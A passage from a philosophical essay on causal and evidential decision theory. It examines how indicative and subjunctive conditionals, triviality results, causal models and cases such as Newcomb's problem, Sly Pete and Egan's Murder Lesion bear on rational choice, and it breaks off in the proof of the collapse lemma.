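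It follows that nobody can be unsure how a coin would have landed while thinking that it might be fair. The simplest case is someone who is certain that the coin was fair. Their credence in "if I had flipped it, it would have landed heads" should be 0.5. If they conditionalize on that sentence, they become certain of it, and Skyrms's thesis then requires them to be certain that the chance of heads was 1. But conditionalizing preserves certainties, so they are still certain that the chance was 0.5.

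Robert Williams had reached a similar result in 2012, starting from the principle that credences should match known chances. Together with Skyrms's thesis, this principle implies that the chance of A □→ S equals the chance of S given A. Lewis's original argument then applies to chances instead of credences.

Schultheis replies that the meaning of a subjunctive depends on what the speaker holds fixed. Someone who knows that a dry match was not struck and did not light should still be nearly certain that it would have lit if struck. To evaluate the conditional, they set aside their knowledge that the match stayed unlit but keep their knowledge that it was dry. Schultheis proposes that an agent who has learned all the initial chances should set its credence in A □→ S to the chance of S given A and the information the agent holds fixed. Learning can change what the agent holds fixed, and so which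 proposition the words "if I had flipped it, it would have landed heads" express. Step 2 of the proof then fails because it treats the conditional as the same proposition before and after learning.

Van Fraassen saved Stalnaker's thesis for indicatives in much the same way, but the move is more surprising for subjunctives, because philosophers usually assume that they do not depend on anyone's information. This dependence causes little trouble for a single calculation of U, because the probabilities only have to be right while the agent deliberates. It fits less well with Gibbard and Harper's view, in which there is a fact about what would happen if the agent took one box, and a friend who can see into the box knows that fact while the agent does not.

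According to *Probabilities of Counterfactuals* (Bradley 2021), Skyrms avoided the problem by taking Lewis's results to show that conditionals have no truth values. He therefore presented his figures as "basic assertability values" rather than probabilities of truth. Adams took the same approach, which has difficulty with conditionals inside longer sentences. Bradley lists Sarah Moss (2013) and Judea Pearl (2000) among those who endorse versions of the view that credences in subjunctives should follow expected conditional chances.

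Bradley rejects this view for a different reason, based on a case known as Morgenbesser's coin. Someone offers you a bet that a fair coin will land heads. You decline, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" now seems certain, because your bet would not have affected the coin. But the chance of heads before the toss was 0.5, and seeing one toss land heads doesn't change your view that the coin is fair. So under Skyrms's thesis, the conditional has a probability of only 0.5.

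Dorothy Edgington's remedy is to update the earlier chances on later facts that do not causally depend on the antecedent. The toss did not depend on the bet, so the conditional gets a probability of 1. Bradley objects that the remedy fails for "if the coin had been tossed, it would have landed heads", said by someone who does not realize that it was tossed and did land heads. The result of a toss depends on the toss, so under Edgington's rule we cannot update on it.

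Bradley's own proposal uses an imaginary expert who reasons perfectly and, at each moment, knows everything physically possible to know by then. Our credence in A □→ S should be our expectation of the expert's credence in S given A. Before the toss, the expert can only assign a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, the expert knows the result and gives both conditionals a probability of 1.

The expert also helps to explain why the rest of us can give an indicative and its matching subjunctive different probabilities. In Bradley's main example, a canny investor called Jim is considering ostrich futures, which look like a bubble. "If Jim invests, he will make a packet" is believable because Jim rarely makes mistakes. "If Jim were to invest, he would make a loss" is also believable, because the market looks bad. Jim's decision is evidence about the market for us, but not for an expert who already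 knows its state, so the expert gives matching indicatives and subjunctives the same probability. In Newcomb's problem, the expert already knows what is in the box. The expected probability of the million given one-boxing is therefore the agent's credence that the million is there, and U favours taking both boxes.

Bradley sets the triviality results aside because he believes others have resolved the conflict. But his proposal does not seem to resolve it, since Schultheis's four steps work just as well with the expert's credences in place of chances. Morgenbesser's coin matters more for regret than for choice, because an agent that has yet to act does not know how a later toss will land. If the agent uses the chances at the moment of choice, past events have a chance of 0 or 1.

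### A problem with wording

*An argument against some causal decision theories*, a post on Schwarz's blog, gives another reason for keeping subjunctives out of the formula for U. Suppose you enjoy walks only in dry weather, and it is raining heavily. A dry walk is worth 5 to you, a wet one −5, and staying in at most 1. The sensible states are "it rains" and "it does not rain". But suppose you describe the second state as "either it does not rain, or I go for a walk if and only if I don't actually go for a walk."

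The added clause contradicts itself, so the new description is logically equivalent to "it does not rain". Inside a subjunctive, though, "actually" still refers to the real world. If you are in fact going to stay in, then in the nearest world where you walk, you walk there although you don't actually walk. The added clause is true in that world, even if it is raining there. So if you are 80% sure that you will stay in, "if I walked, the second state would hold" has a probability of at least 0.8. The formula then gives:

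U(walk) ≥ 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3

U(stay in) ≤ 1

According to this calculation, you should walk in the rain, even though only the description of a state has changed. A causal theorist could ban the word "actually" from descriptions of states without losing anything, but this would add another condition to those that already exclude backtracking and states like "one year away from going to the zoo".

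### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's final theory does without subjunctives in the formula. A dependency hypothesis, as he defined it, is a proposition that settles in full detail which of the things that matter to the agent its present acts influence, and how. Writing K for such a hypothesis, and V(A and K) for the value of doing A if K is true, Gallow gives Lewis's formula as:

U(A) = the sum, over all dependency hypotheses K, of P(K) × V(A and K)

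V satisfies the same equation with P(K|A) in place of P(K). EDT and CDT therefore disagree only about whether the act should count as evidence for a dependency hypothesis. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses that matter are that the million is there whatever the agent does and that it is not there whatever the agent does. When considering one-boxing, an evidentialist gives the first hypothesis a weight of 0.99, while a causal theorist gives it the agent's current credence in it.

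Lewis thought that each dependency hypothesis amounts to a set of conditionals about chances, one for each act, but he proposed this "much more tentatively" than the formula. Skyrms described the hypotheses without conditionals. On his account, each hypothesis completely specifies the factors that are causally relevant to the outcome and outside the agent's influence. On either account, the agent needs credences only in the hypotheses, which it can treat as ordinary propositions about the world. The formula avoids triviality because it does not require the probability of a conditional to equal a conditional probability or an expected chance.

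### Interventions in causal models

Structural causal models show more explicitly what depends on what. Each equation in a model gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. The uncertainty is represented by a probability distribution over the variables whose values the model does not explain. To work out what would happen if an agent did A, we replace the equation for the agent's act with one that sets the act to A, leave the other equations unchanged, and recalculate. This is called an intervention. In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour based a version of CDT on interventions.

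*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) proposes causal models as a foundation for decision theory. Let U be the utility an agent receives, not the causal theorist's formula. EDT selects the act with the highest E(U|A=a), the expected utility among agents who do a. CDT selects the act with the highest E(U(a)), the expected utility if an intervention set everyone's act to a. In the paper's model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's traits and decision theory influence both the prediction and the act, but the act does not influence the prediction. An intervention that changes the act from taking one box to taking both therefore adds exactly $1,000 to what the agent receives.

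We can also use the model to intervene on the agent's decision theory. Suppose a policymaker could make everyone follow EDT or make everyone follow CDT. Let Δ be the amount by which CDT raises the probability that the predictor foresees two-boxing. Sjölander shows that people do better on average under CDT only if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one. With the usual prizes this ratio is 0.001, so EDT is the more profitable policy whenever Δ is above 0.001. The model therefore supports two-boxing if we intervene on the act, but a policy of one-boxing if we intervene on the decision theory.

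Sjölander's definition of CDT differs from the one most philosophers use, because its expectations are averages over a population. Suppose that smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the rest. If everyone followed this CDT with correct beliefs about the population, everyone would smoke, including those it is bad for. He therefore recommends "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximizes its own expected utility under an intervention. He suspects that some philosophers already meant this by CDT. That seems likely, since Stalnaker's smoker was asking about his own risk of cancer.

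Models of this kind remove most of the ambiguity of "would", but only because they are given the causal information in advance. An agent that is unsure which model is correct also needs a way to average over models. Huber observes in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that one existing averaging method gives different advice depending on how the agent divides up the possible states.

Huber's main result, for models without causal loops, connects interventions with the two operations in the table of four worlds. Once we fix the values of the unexplained variables, the equations have a single solution, which is one possible world. An intervention changes an equation, and the changed equations also have a single solution for those values. Intervening therefore moves the probability of each original world to one new world, which is what imaging does.

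The worlds that an intervention would produce violate the original equations, and most treatments leave them out of the probability space. Huber includes them and gives them some probability from the start, so an agent can condition on being in one of them. He proves that the resulting probabilities are the same as those from imaging. In Fusco's example, the agent conditions on somebody having set coin A to heads regardless of its bias, which yields 0.5. Conditioning only on A having come up heads yields 0.82.

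Huber concludes that at least one version of CDT is a form of EDT in which agents condition on their total evidence, normally including the information that they bring about the act themselves. This doesn't revive Stalnaker's thesis for subjunctives, because the agent conditions on something stronger than the antecedent. It probably won't settle Newcomb's problem either, because a one-boxer can accept the theorem and deny that choosing a box is an intervention in the required sense. An intervention makes the act independent of its usual causes, which the predictor relied on. An agent that believed its choice was independent of those causes would have no reason to expect the predictor to be right about it.

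Triviality therefore leaves CDT in much the same position as EDT. Both rules can do without the probabilities of conditionals, but then neither can be interpreted simply as averaging over facts about what will happen (EDT) or would happen (CDT) if the agent acts. *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions* (Elstein and Williams 2014) bases CDT on counterfactual supposition and treats conditional chance as the standard for supposing well, much as an evidentialist can use the Ramsey test without conditional propositions. An evidentialist can calculate P(S|A) from credences in ordinary propositions, but a causal theorist also needs information about what the act can influence, which causal theorists have always regarded as the point of their theory. This information can come from chances, a measure of nearness or a causal model.

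## Which conditionals guide deliberation

An agent can calculate V or U without assigning a probability to any conditional, but people rarely calculate when deciding. They think and give each other advice in conditionals. If the correspondence claim is right, a causal theorist should rely only on the subjunctive ones.

Many causal theorists, including Gibbard and Harper, have assumed that subjunctive conditionals guide deliberation. Joyce held that causation "is best understood in subjunctive terms". Yet everyday advice mostly uses indicatives. Krzyżanowska's *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (2018) gives the example "If we take a cab, we won't be late for the concert." This is a good reason to take a cab, and rewording it with "were to" does not make it a better one. Philosophers distrust indicatives because some well-founded ones would be terrible advice. The best-known case is a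 poker game.

### Sly Pete

Gibbard (1980), in *Two Recent Theories of Conditionals*, set the game on a Mississippi riverboat. Sly Pete has to call, which means matching Mr. Stone's bet so that they compare hands, or fold and give up the pot. Gibbard has two henchmen on board, Zack and Jack. Zack sees Stone's hand, which is quite good, and signals its contents to Pete. Jack sees both hands and knows that Stone's is better. Then the onlookers have to leave. A few minutes later Gibbard receives a note from each henchman. Zack wrote "If Pete called, he won" and Jack wrote "If Pete called, he lost." Gibbard trusts both men but does not know who wrote which note. Schwarz quotes the passage in *Gibbard and Jackson on the probability of conditionals*.

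Neither man has made a mistake. Zack knows that Pete is cheating and that Pete would call only with a winning hand. Jack knows that Pete has a losing hand. Gibbard can believe both notes and conclude that Pete folded. But suppose that each note expresses a proposition, and that "if A, S" and "if A, not S" can't both be true when A is possible. Then one of these faultless notes must be false. Gibbard took this as a reason to deny that indicatives have truth conditions, much as Ciardelli and Ommundsen did with their three marbles.

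The case matters to decision theory at an earlier point, while Pete is still deciding. Zack can then assert "If Pete calls, he will win", and Jack can assert "If Pete calls, he will lose." Both have good grounds, but Pete needs to hear Jack's sentence, because he would lose if he called on the strength of Zack's.

Suppose Zack thinks there is a 50% chance that Pete has the better hand. He expects Pete to call 98% of the time with a better hand and 2% of the time with a worse one. For Zack, P(win|call) is then 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.01), or 0.98.

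Krzyżanowska takes the story to illustrate what is wrong with EDT, and follows the philosopher Keith DeRose in comparing a one-boxer to someone who acts on Zack's sentence. The comparison is inexact, and the story does not refute EDT, because V uses the agent's own credences. Pete can see his own cards and knows Stone's from the signal, so his P(win|call) is close to 0, and EDT recommends folding. Zack's probability is high only because he knows less than Pete. The story does show that an indicative one person can properly assert may be bad advice for another, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base choices on indicatives.

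### DeRose's thesis

DeRose argued in 2010 that the conditionals of deliberation are indicatives. He started from conditionals about the future. Anyone can accept the indicative about Oswald and reject the subjunctive, but this is harder when both conditionals are about the future. In an example of DeRose's that Dohrn discusses in *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation*, someone claims that Eve will sin if he puts her in a certain situation, but that she wouldn't sin if he were to put her in it. That sounds like a contradiction. DeRose concluded that "if I were to" sentences mean nearly the same as "if I do" sentences and belong with the indicatives. On his account, "were to" calls attention to the possibility that the act will not happen.

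DeRose used the case of Sophie to explain what is wrong with Zack's advice. Sophie is choosing between a seminary and the army. She knows that choosing the seminary would be strong evidence that she has a genetic condition, and that the condition almost always kills people before they are 40. She can properly accept "If I go to seminary, I will die before the age of 40." But this gives her no reason to join the army, because her choice doesn't affect whether she has the condition.

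DeRose's diagnosis is that Sophie's conditional rests on backtracking grounds:

1. She supposes that she chooses the seminary.
2. She reasons back to the genetic condition that would explain the choice.
3. She reasons forward from the condition to an early death.

Zack similarly reasons that if Pete calls, it will be because he has the better hand, and so he will win. Jack reasons only forwards, from the call to Pete's loss. DeRose held that an indicative is useless in deliberation when it depends on backtracking grounds. He also thought that "were to" signals the absence of such grounds, which is why Zack can assert "If Pete calls, he will win" but not "If Pete were to call, he would win."

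On this account, a two-boxer can deliberate entirely in the indicative. "If I take one box, I will get the million" depends on backtracking, which here means reasoning from the choice back to whatever the predictor detected, but "If I take both boxes, I will get $1,000 more than the opaque box holds" does not. The causal theorist's advice then comes from excluding indicatives that rest on backtracking, and the subjunctive mood is at most a convenient sign that a conditional doesn't rest on it.

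The claim that the two forms mean much the same is harder to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every theory must explain the easy step from "will" to "would", but that step does not work for some pairs about the future. Cantwell imagines the proud chief engineer of a dam whose staff have found no cracks. She can say that if the dam had been going to break tomorrow, her engineers would have discovered cracks. She would not say that if it breaks tomorrow, they have discovered cracks. She would sooner say that if it breaks, they are less skilled than she thought. DeRose could answer that "had been going to" is a different construction from "were to". That seems fair, but it narrows his claim.

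David Barnett rejected DeRose's account in 2012 and defended a rival one, and DeRose (2012) replied to three of his objections. The first was to the way DeRose classified conditionals about the future. The second was that DeRose used the concept of deliberation to explain what "were to" sentences mean, and so required too much of anyone who merely understands "If the house were not painted, it would soon look shabby." The third concerned whether DeRose's theory gives the two forms different literal contents. DeRose answered that it does, in ways that matter to how they work in deliberation. This answer concedes some ground, because if that difference in content is what makes "were to" sentences better guides to action, then someone who favours subjunctives has most of what they wanted. The remaining dispute is then largely about which family of conditionals these sentences belong to.

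### Are backtracking grounds the problem?

Dohrn accepts that Zack's sentence is useless to Pete but doubts that backtracking is the reason. Someone in Zack's position can know Pete's method, which is to find out the cards and call if and only if he has the better hand. They can then infer "If Pete calls, he will win" directly, without supposing the call and looking for its cause. Dohrn suggests that the sentence is useless because Pete would have to abandon the method to use it. If he reasoned "If I call, I will win, so I should call", he would no longer be choosing by the cards, and there would be no reason to believe the conditional. More generally, Dohrn holds that a conditional is useless in deliberation when it is acceptable only as long as the deliberation does not depend on it.

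This account of the poker game is attractive, but it has a surprising consequence for Newcomb's problem. An agent may reason "If I take one box, I will get the million, so I should take one box." A good predictor foresees this reasoning, so the agent can act on the conditional without undermining it. Dohrn's test therefore allows the one-boxer's indicative, whereas DeRose's excludes it, even though the two tests agree about Pete.

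Dohrn also thinks that backtracking grounds sometimes belong in deliberation. Someone who believes that people should visit an exhibition only out of love for the art may realize that if he goes, it will be out of snobbery, and reasonably stay at home. This case is somewhat unusual because his reason for going is part of what he objects to. Dohrn's other examples are cases from Andy Egan in which an act is evidence about what the act itself would cause.

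Krzyżanowska argues that backtracking grounds are neither sufficient nor necessary for bad advice. To show that they are not sufficient, she considers "If Malcolm wants a well-paid job, he should study law." A speaker might arrive at this by supposing that Malcolm later has the job, then reasoning back to what he could do now to get it. The advice is good even though the speaker reasons backwards in time.

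To show that such grounds are not necessary, Krzyżanowska describes Felix, who wants to be able to wear anything, however extravagant, and has bought a purple suede jacket. His friend Felicity says that if he wears that jacket, he will be able to wear just about anything. Wearing it would show that he is confident but would not make him so, and Felix should therefore not treat the remark as advice. Krzyżanowska denies that this involves backtracking, because being comfortable in extravagant clothes does not cause the ability to wear one particular jacket, which is only one case of that general disposition.

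Neither example is decisive. Someone advising Malcolm starts from an end and reasons backwards to a means, whereas Sophie infers an existing fact from an act she only supposes. DeRose was targeting Sophie's kind of inference, not the adviser's. (A referee pointed out to Krzyżanowska that the adviser might instead know that law pays well and not reason backwards at all.) Felix's confidence may not cause his ability to wear the jacket, but it surely helps cause him to wear it, which is what the antecedent is about.

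Krzyżanowska's own explanation draws on the view that an indicative expresses an inference from its antecedent to its consequent. The inference may be deductive, inductive (based on statistics) or abductive, which means that it goes from a fact to the best explanation of that fact. She holds that the useless conditionals are those that depend on an abductive step. Two sentences about a man called Charlie, who is secretly short of money, illustrate the difference:

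- "If Charlie buys a Maserati, he will be able to afford a five-star hotel." The best explanation of the purchase would be that he is rich, and rich people can afford such hotels. This is no help to Charlie.
- "If Charlie buys a Maserati, it will cost him €100,000 or more." This follows from the price list, and Charlie should certainly bear it in mind.

Her account also covers useful conditionals that do not describe a causal process, such as "If you get a Golden Retriever, it will be a friendly dog." Your choice determines which dog you get but does not make that dog friendly.

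In practice this test comes close to DeRose's. Both exclude conditionals that we believe because the act would reveal something about the circumstances behind it, including the one-boxer's indicative. Krzyżanowska's reason for ignoring such conditionals is that someone deciding whether to act wants to know what the act can bring about, not what would explain it. A one-boxer rejects this, so the test describes the causal theorist's practice without giving a one-boxer a reason to adopt it.

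### Causal decision theory in the indicative

Cantwell goes further than DeRose and builds a version of CDT out of indicatives. He distinguishes live possibilities, which are ways the future can still go, from dead ones, which were once live. He argues that indicatives are only about live possibilities, while subjunctives can also be about dead ones. A future without Kennedy's murder was live before the shooting and dead afterwards, so we now need a subjunctive to talk about it. An agent making a decision cares about what can still happen, so on this view the indicative is the natural conditional to use.

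Cantwell thinks Gibbard and Harper created a problem for themselves by choosing the subjunctive. Subjunctives can describe possibilities that the past has already ruled out, so an agent can say "If I were to choose both boxes, the predictor might have foreseen it". Horgan defended taking one box this way. Cantwell sees no such problem for indicatives, since it makes no sense to say that if the future goes a certain way, the past is different from the actual past.

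In Cantwell's theory, the world is a tree whose branches share a past and divide as time passes. "If A, S" is true if S holds on a selected live branch where A holds. If the agent does A, the selected branch is the actual one. If A holds on no live branch, the conditional is neither true nor false. The conditional's probability, as on de Finetti's account, is the probability that it is true given that it has a truth value. Cantwell proves that this equals the probability of S after a form of imaging on A, and that the probabilities for each act add up to 1, so they can serve as the weights in U.

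The advice for Newcomb's problem depends on whether the agent's choice is open. The undecided agent in the imaging example has a credence of 0.495 in each combination of act and box contents where the predictor is right, and 0.005 in each where it is wrong.

- **The choice is open.** Both acts are live whatever the box contains. "If I take one box, I will get the million" is true whenever the million is there, so its probability is 0.5. The matching conditional about taking both boxes also has a probability of 0.5, and the agent should take both.
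- **The choice is already determined.** Only one act is live. "If I take one box, I will get the million" has a truth value only if the agent does take one box, so its probability is 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005), or 0.99. For taking both boxes the corresponding figure is 0.01, so the agent should take one.

Cantwell concludes that the usual short description of Newcomb's problem contains too little information to settle what the agent should do. His theory is also very sensitive to an agent's doubts about free will. Suppose the agent has a credence of d that its choice is determined, and thinks that whether it is determined has no bearing on what it will choose or what is in the box. On Cantwell's formula, one-boxing is the better choice once d exceeds about 0.002. Hardly anyone is 99.8% sure that their choices are open, so under a theory designed to support CDT, almost everybody should take one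 box.

*The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno 2020) uses an even simpler conditional, the material conditional "not A, or S". This conditional gave absurd results when we used its probability to weight an outcome, but Bonanno avoids the problem by never giving conditionals probabilities. In the basic version of his model, an agent believes a conditional if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. He also assumes that while the agent deliberates, it considers every available act possible. "Not A, or S" is automatically true in worlds without A, so the agent believes it exactly when S is true in every world with A that it considers possible. Since there is at least one such world, the agent cannot believe both "if A, S" and "if A, not S".

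Bonanno retells Pete's story with three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Pete holds the 1 and his opponent, Gus, holds the 2. Pete can quit and keep the $1,000 he has won, or play, which doubles his money if his card is higher and loses it all if his card is lower. Zack sees only Gus's card and believes Pete is rational. In every world Zack considers possible, Pete either holds the 3 and plays or holds the 1 and quits, so Zack believes "Pete does not play, or he wins." Jack, who sees both cards, believes "Pete does not play, or he loses." Pete quits, so both material conditionals are true. This removes Gibbard's puzzle about how two faultless notes can both be true, but it does so by making any two conditionals with the same false antecedent true, even when their consequents are opposite.

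The model can also handle uncertain outcomes by giving the agent probabilities for the circumstances it might be in, but none for its own acts. Bonanno requires these probabilities to be the same whichever act the agent supposes. He acknowledges that this rules out believing that the opaque box will be empty if one takes both boxes and full if one takes only that box. He defends the requirement by arguing that someone who is really choosing must regard the choice as free, and so cannot treat it as evidence. Given this requirement, almost any conditional would support two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so the model's support for two-boxing comes from the requirement rather than from the material conditional.

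Bonanno agrees with DeRose that "if I take" and "if I were to take" express the same belief, and attributes the difference in wording to timing. In his example, a hotel guest called Bob wants a hot shower and thinks the right-hand tap runs cold. While Bob is deciding, he thinks "If I turn on the right tap, I will get cold water." Once he has settled on the left tap, he would say "If I were to turn on the right one, I would get cold water", and after his shower, "If I had turned it on, I would have got cold water." Bob has to switch in this model because, after he decides, the material conditional "I do not turn on the right tap, or S" is true for every S, so it can no longer express what he believes about that tap. Bonanno therefore counts the "were to" sentence as true if Bob believed the matching indicative before he decided.

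### Two readings of the same sentence

DeRose and Krzyżanowska tried to sort conditionals by the reasoning behind them. Stefan Kaufmann's distinction between global and local readings allows us to do this with numbers. Suppose there are two hypotheses about the circumstances, X and Y, exactly one of which is true. Fusco and Mandelkern give the probability of "if A, S" on each reading as:

Global: P(X|A) × P(S|A and X) + P(Y|A) × P(S|A and Y)

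Local: P(X) × P(S|A and X) + P(Y) × P(S|A and Y)

The global formula always equals P(S|A). Kaufmann calls the step from P(X) to P(X|A) abduction. The global reading includes this step, which Krzyżanowska blames for bad advice, and the local reading leaves it out.

For the cars with faulty software, let X be "the car is sound" and Y "the car is faulty". Of every 599 crashes, 99 involve sound cars and 500 involve faulty ones, so supposing a crash lowers the probability of X from 0.99 to 0.165 and raises that of Y from 0.01 to 0.835. The airbag opens in 99% of sound cars' crashes and 1% of faulty cars' crashes. The formulas therefore give "If the car crashes, the airbag will open" these probabilities:

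Global: 0.165 × 0.99 + 0.835 × 0.01 = 0.17

Local: 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.98

The right number depends on what the antecedent describes. If a test driver picks one of these cars at random and crashes it on purpose, the airbag will open about 98% of the time, because a deliberate crash is not evidence about the software. A buyer who wonders how well protected she will be in an accident should use 17%, because any accident she has will probably be caused by the fault.

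Fusco and Mandelkern also describe a patient whose rash must come from one of two diseases, X or Y. One of her two doctors always tells the truth and the other always lies. Doctor A says that she probably has X, and that if she has X, she should take aspirin. Doctor B says that she probably has Y, but that if she has X, she should not take aspirin. If she has no idea whom to trust, a local reading gives "if I have X, I should take aspirin" a probability of 0.5. But finding out that she has X would be strong evidence that Doctor A is the honest one, and she should then be fairly confident about taking aspirin. The global reading is therefore the better guide when she may discover that the antecedent is true.

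Fusco's single formula covers both situations. It gives causal expected utility when the agent supposes a particular act, and evidential expected utility when the agent supposes only a tautology, which amounts to waiting to see what happens. An evidentialist can accept both figures for the airbag, as with Fusco's two coins, because crashing a car on purpose is no evidence of a fault.

In Newcomb's problem the agent's own act is evidence, so the two rules give different advice. Let X be "the million is there" and Y "the million is not there", each with a credence of 0.5:

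| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "If I take one box, I will get $1,000,000" | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "If I take both boxes, I will get $1,001,000" | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Expected amount from one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected amount from both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The expected amounts are the values of V in the global column and of U in the local column. As Fusco and Mandelkern point out, both theories therefore add up the values of possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the same indicative sentences. They differ only in which reading of those sentences they use.

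But the local reading matches U only if we choose the right hypotheses. Suppose we replace X and Y with "the predictor is right", which has a probability of 0.99, and "the predictor is wrong", which has a probability of 0.01. An agent that takes one box gets the million if the predictor is right and nothing if the predictor is wrong. The local formula then gives one-boxing a value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, or 0.99, and the agent takes one box. To get U, we need hypotheses that describe circumstances the act does not influence, as Lewis's dependency hypotheses do. So the local reading needs causal information from outside the conditional, just as imaging did.

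### Subjunctives that reason backwards

Subjunctives are ambiguous in the same way. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* borrows an example from Frank Jackson. You are standing on a building with no safety net below. A friend says that if you were to jump, you would die. You answer that you have no death wish, so if you were to jump, there would be a safety net and you would survive. Both remarks seem true, though they have the same antecedent and opposite consequents. Gallow's explanation is that your friend holds fixed the lack of a net, while you hold fixed your wish to live.

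Jackson thought that you had confused an indicative with a subjunctive, and that your remark is false if we read it as a subjunctive. This would preserve the link between mood and reading, but it is hard to believe of every such case. Lewis, who thought that subjunctives normally do not backtrack, gave an example of one that does. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Dohrn notes that the conclusion sounds just as good when phrased as "If Jim were to ask Jack for help later today, Jack would help him." This counts against DeRose's view that "were to" signals the absence of such grounds.

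According to Dohrn, we evaluate a "were to" sentence by considering several ways in which the antecedent might come about. Pete might call because he has good cards, or he might call after some small, unexplained change of mind, whatever his cards are. Someone who knows only Pete's method expects him to win in the first case but not necessarily in the second, so they will not assert "If Pete were to call, he would win." On this view, "were to" makes the backtracking reading less likely without excluding it.

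The same ambiguity arises in Fusco and Mandelkern's car example. "If the car you got were to crash, the airbag would deploy" sounds nearly certain. They count this against Skyrms's thesis because they take the expected chance of the airbag deploying given a crash to be low. But that expected chance depends on the time at which we take the chances. Before the dealer picks a car, the chance that the airbag deploys given a crash is 0.17. Once the buyer has a particular car, that chance is either 0.99 or 0.01, and her expectation of it is 0.98.

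Either mood, then, can go with either reading. The figures in this table are for the undecided agent in Newcomb's problem:

| | Holds fixed what the act does not influence | Treats the act as evidence about the circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicative** | "If Pete calls, he will lose." "If I take one box, I will get the million": 0.5 | "If Pete calls, he will win." "If I take one box, I will get the million": 0.99 |
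| **Subjunctive** | "If you were to jump, you would die." "If I took one box, I would get the million": 0.5 | "If I were to jump, there would be a safety net." "If I took one box, I would get the million": 0.99 |

An agent who uses the left-hand column takes both boxes, and an agent who uses the right-hand column takes one, whichever row their conditionals are in. The correspondence claim is therefore false as a claim about grammar. It does describe a tendency, which is strong in conditionals about the past, such as the Oswald pair, but much weaker in the conditionals about the future that people use to decide. We could correct the claim by matching EDT and CDT to the readings in the two columns instead. But this would do little to explain the two rules, because we have to know what an act influences before we can tell the readings apart.

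## Conditionals after learning one's own act

After an agent does A, its credence in "if I did A, S would follow" may change, because the choice can be evidence about the circumstances in which the agent made it. An agent that foresees this change has to decide whether to use the later credence when choosing.

### Murder Lesion

The best-known case for using the later credence comes from *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005). Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Hitting him would be very good for her, but missing would be very bad, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts. She has practised at a shooting range, and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks that if she shot, she would probably hit. But she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them likely to attempt murder and likely to miss.

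Egan gives a hit a value of 10, a miss −10 and refraining 0. To complete the example, suppose that Mary has credence 0.2 that she has the lesion. She thinks she will shoot with probability 0.9 if she has it and 0.05 if she does not, and that her shot would hit only if she does not have it. Her credences are then:

| | Shoots | Refrains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| No lesion | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
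| Total | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1 |

Shooting does not affect whether she has the lesion, so "if I shot, I would hit" is true exactly when she does not have it. Her credence in the conditional is therefore 0.8. Given that she shoots, however, its probability is only 0.04 / 0.22, or about 0.18. This is also the probability that she hits, given that she shoots.

U(shoot) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

V(shoot) = 0.18 × 10 + 0.82 × (−10) = −6.4

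Refraining has a value of 0 under both rules, so CDT tells Mary to shoot and EDT tells her not to.

Egan thinks it would be irrational for Mary to shoot, but he is not an evidentialist. He also describes Susan, who knows that smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because a single condition tends to cause both. He thinks Susan should smoke if she wants to, as CDT advises. If Susan has the condition, it can give her cancer whether or not she smokes, whereas Mary's lesion can make her miss only if she shoots. Egan's principle is that, of two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. Susan does not expect smoking to cause anything bad, but Mary should expect that if she shoots, her shot will cause something bad.

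Some people told Egan they had no clear intuition about Mary, but nearly everyone shared his intuition about Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation* points out that Paul's reason for not pressing has the same structure as Sophie's reasoning about the seminary. Paul supposes that he presses, infers that he must have been a psychopath already, and concludes that he will die. The paper uses the case against DeRose's ban on backtracking grounds, since the ban would exclude the conditional that should stop Paul from pressing.

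In a more extreme case, a time traveller wants to save a document from the fire at the library of Alexandria. She can smuggle it out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. With good equipment and plenty of time to plan, she may be confident that if she tried to prevent the fire, she would succeed. But she knows that the fire happened, so if she does try, she is certain to fail.

### The argument from anticipation

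Egan wrote that he had no theory to put in CDT's place. In her paper on the collapse lemma, Fusco draws a general argument from his cases. If Mary shoots, she will know that she has shot. If she updates by conditionalization, her credence in "if I shot, I would hit" will fall from 0.8 to 0.18. People should normally regard their later credences as better informed than their present ones, and Mary can already work out what this one will be. So she should use 0.18 to evaluate shooting. Replacing each weight in U in this way gives a new formula:

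U*(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(A □→ S|A) × D(A and S)

This view seems to fall between CDT and EDT. Like CDT, it uses conditionals about what an act would bring about, but the act also counts as evidence about which of those conditionals are true. One might hope that on this view Mary should not shoot, while Susan should still smoke and the agent in Newcomb's problem should still take both boxes.

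### The collapse lemma

A result in Gibbard and Harper's original paper destroys that hope. They had derived from modus ponens and conditional excluded middle that when A is true, A □→ S is true exactly when S is. The proof of the lemma uses this equivalence:

1. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A □→ S|A) = P(A and (A □→ S)) / P(A).
2. By the equivalence, "A and (A □→ S)" is true in exactly the same cases as "A and S".
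3. So P(A □→ S|A) = P(A and S) / P(A) = P(S|A).

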